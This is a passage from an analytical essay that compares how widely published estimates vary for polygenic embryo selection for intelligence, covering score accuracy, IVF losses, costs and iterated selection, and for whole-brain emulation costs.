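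The score also often fails to identify which sibling will rank highest on a trait. Karavani and colleagues tested a height score that explained about 24% of the variance in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Nucleus's intelligence score is slightly less accurate than this height score. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The company said it would appeal. Both sides could be right, since selecting embryos by score can raise IQ on average even if it usually misses the embryo that would have the highest.

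Losses during IVF are a more serious problem for the estimates. The best embryo may not survive freezing, and the second-best may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included these losses for two real groups of patients, the gain from a 2016 score fell from about 3 points to 0.39 and 0.68. The gain is proportional to r, so with Nucleus's score the gains would be about 0.9 and 1.6. Many IVF patients are older and produce few eggs, so younger couples could do better, but few published figures account for IVF losses.

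No study has yet followed selected children to adulthood. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first birth after polygenic selection to mid-2020, so that child will not turn 18 until 2038. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the practice experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, citing a lack of evidence that it is safe and effective. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says scientists are divided over it.

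### What parents and companies pay

According to Femtech Insider, an IVF cycle in the United States costs up to $25,000, and many women have three to six cycles. At $25,000 per cycle, treatment costs $75,000 to $150,000, not including embryo scoring.

Prices for scoring vary more. The 2016 analysis estimated $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, or $3,500 for ten, for a couple already having IVF. The *Wall Street Journal* report gives prices of up to $50,000 for tests that cover both IQ and disease. A November 2026 podcast episode about Herasight's service is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*.

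Published budgets for whole programmes are harder to find. The nearest equivalent is the money companies have raised. Nucleus raised $32 million, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nucleus Genomics*. That is far less than the cost of a human brain scan, but it pays for analysing data that public projects have already collected. Companies' budgets exclude the much larger cost of building the UK Biobank and similar databases.

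### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes if laboratories could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Technicians would choose the best embryos, extract their stem cells, turn those cells into new eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine these to make the next generation of embryos. They would repeat this for several generations without anyone being born.

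If every round added the 7 points that a correlation of 0.45 gives for the best of ten, ten rounds would add 70 points in about five years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation to select from. Many variants in a score are also just markers, which predict intelligence because people tend to inherit them together with the variants that affect it. Each round of crossing separates some of these pairs, so the score becomes less accurate. The score is also based on people alive today, so nobody can check its predictions for combinations of variants that no person has ever had.

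Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* puts the theoretical potential much higher, at more than 1,000 IQ points, by analogy with the breeding of chickens and other farm species. It concedes that IQ scores may mean nothing at that level. A gain of 1,000 points is about 300 times the gain Karavani and colleagues found from selecting among ten embryos.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives rough costs for each route, several of them with question marks:

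| Route | Cost | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | $1,000 to $5,000 | Under 15 points | Too few eggs |
| Choosing among hundreds, using lab-grown eggs | $5,000 to over $100,000 | 15 to 75 points | Making healthy human eggs |
| Repeated selection | $1 million to $100 million | Many standard deviations | Making eggs and sperm reliably, over and over |
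| Editing embryos | Under $10,000 | Unknown | Finding the right variants, and editing errors |
| Building a genome from scratch | $30 million to $1 billion | The theoretical maximum | Errors in the DNA |

The 75 points in the second row conflict with the formula, which gives only 24 points for a perfect score and 1,000 embryos. The same analysis later gives an estimate of 15 to 30 points in practice, which is more plausible.

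Repeated selection could cost little per child. Shulman and Bostrom noted that many children could share the fixed costs, so a $100 million programme that produced 10,000 children would cost $10,000 per child, plus the cost of IVF. But the children would be less closely related to their parents, and the programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle.

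Editing would avoid the shortage of embryos by changing one embryo's DNA directly, but a score can work well without anyone knowing which variants cause the effect. If each causal variant added 0.2 points and only a third of the edited variants were causal, a hundred perfect edits would add about 7 points, no more than choosing among ten embryos. Each edit could also damage the DNA elsewhere. Children have been born from edited embryos, but those edits were not for intelligence. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

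Nobody knows whether repeated selection or large-scale editing would work safely in humans. Estimates of their gains therefore depend on untested assumptions about biology, much as estimates for emulation do.

### Comparing the spreads

Estimates for genetic enhancement measure a benefit, in IQ points per child, while estimates for brain emulation measure a requirement, in FLOP/s. Dividing the highest estimate by the lowest for each technology removes the units, so the two ranges can be compared. Converting both sets of estimates to money makes the comparison fairer.

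In the cheapest case for embryo selection, a couple already having IVF pays $3,500 to score ten embryos and gains 7.2 points, or about $490 per point. In an expensive case, a couple has one $25,000 IVF cycle only for selection, pays $50,000 for the tests and gains 0.9 points after losses, or about $80,000 per point. The emulation rows combine the scanning and computing costs already calculated for spiking networks, compartments and small molecules.

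| Estimate | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the best of ten embryos | 3 points | 7.2 points | 2.4 |
| Cost per IQ point from selection | $490 | $80,000 | 160 |
| Cost of genetic enhancement by any route | $1,000 | $1 billion | 1 million |
| Cost of an emulation, levels 4 and 5 | $8.5 billion | $490 billion | 58 |
| Cost of an emulation, levels 4 to 6 | $8.5 billion | $450 trillion | 53,000 |
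| Computing for an emulation, published range | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP/s | 10^15 |

The usual comparison is between the first row and the last, which are the best-measured number in one field and the least certain number in the other. The difference in uncertainty is much smaller when both fields are compared in money. If an emulation could leave out molecules, the high and low estimates of its total cost would differ by a smaller factor than those for the current cost of an IQ point from embryo selection. This somewhat understates the uncertainty about emulation, because its rows leave out inefficient software, fitting the model to data and the possibility that the whole project fails.

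Much of the 2.4-fold difference reflects progress rather than uncertainty, because the low figure comes from a 2019 score and the high one from a 2026 score. For emulation, by contrast, nobody has ruled out either the small-molecule or the protein level since 2008.

### Better evidence or a smaller goal

Evidence has narrowed the range of estimates for selection. The studies listed in *SRG 4* could predict only about 1% to 2% of the variation in intelligence from DNA. At 1%, r is 0.1 and the best of ten embryos gains 1.6 points. The hypothetical perfect score gave a gain of 11.5 points, so the range was about sevenfold. Larger genetic studies and tests on siblings have since reduced it to 2.4-fold, a narrowing of about half an order of magnitude.

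Widening the goal has a larger effect. If genetic enhancement includes repeated selection, estimated gains range from 3 points to 70 on the simple calculation above, or to 1,000 on the most extravagant one, which widens the range by one to two orders of magnitude. By this crude accounting, the smaller goal explains about two-thirds to four-fifths of the narrowness, and better evidence explains the rest.

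Embryo selection can aim for a small improvement because an embryo already contains working instructions for building a brain. Nobody has to understand those instructions to choose between embryos, and the genetic score used to rank them only has to predict slightly better than chance. An emulation, by contrast, has to reproduce the brain's workings explicitly, so it can fail if its builders misunderstand any of the processes involved.

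Cost estimates for emulation also span a narrower range when the brain is smaller. A fly emulation needs so little computing that adding compartments to its neuron models hardly changes the project's cost. In this respect, it resembles embryo selection more than human emulation.

Geneticists can test a polygenic score on tens of thousands of existing siblings, but neuroscientists have no finished emulations to compare with the original brains. The nearest equivalent would be a blind test of models of a small animal at several levels of detail.

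### Choosing between programmes

A narrow range makes budgeting easier. A health service that offered embryo scoring to 10,000 couples could predict the average gain fairly well if it knew how many embryos each couple had and if the score had been tested on siblings of similar ancestry. It could not plan a human emulation this way because the price of the computer is so uncertain.

But whether a genetic gain is worth paying for also depends on the value of an IQ point. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that, for the same genetic gain, selection with a 2016 score would lose an American couple $358 on average at the lowest published value and earn them $6,230 at the highest.

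A ratio of high to low estimates also cannot include zero or negative results. Carmi Lab warns that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a greater risk of autism and anorexia, so selection could do some children more harm than good. If all the estimates rely on one formula that leaves out such harms, their close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

A wide range of estimates can make a cheap experiment very valuable, so it does not by itself count against a programme. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that emulating a human brain requires modelling molecules in every compartment, which would make the computer unaffordable. Spending $40 billion on scanning and proofreading first would waste $20 billion on average. Spending $300 million on small-animal tests first would avoid most of that loss if the results carried over to humans. In genetic enhancement,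 a more accurate estimate of r could save each couple far less, because it could reveal a difference of only a few IQ points.
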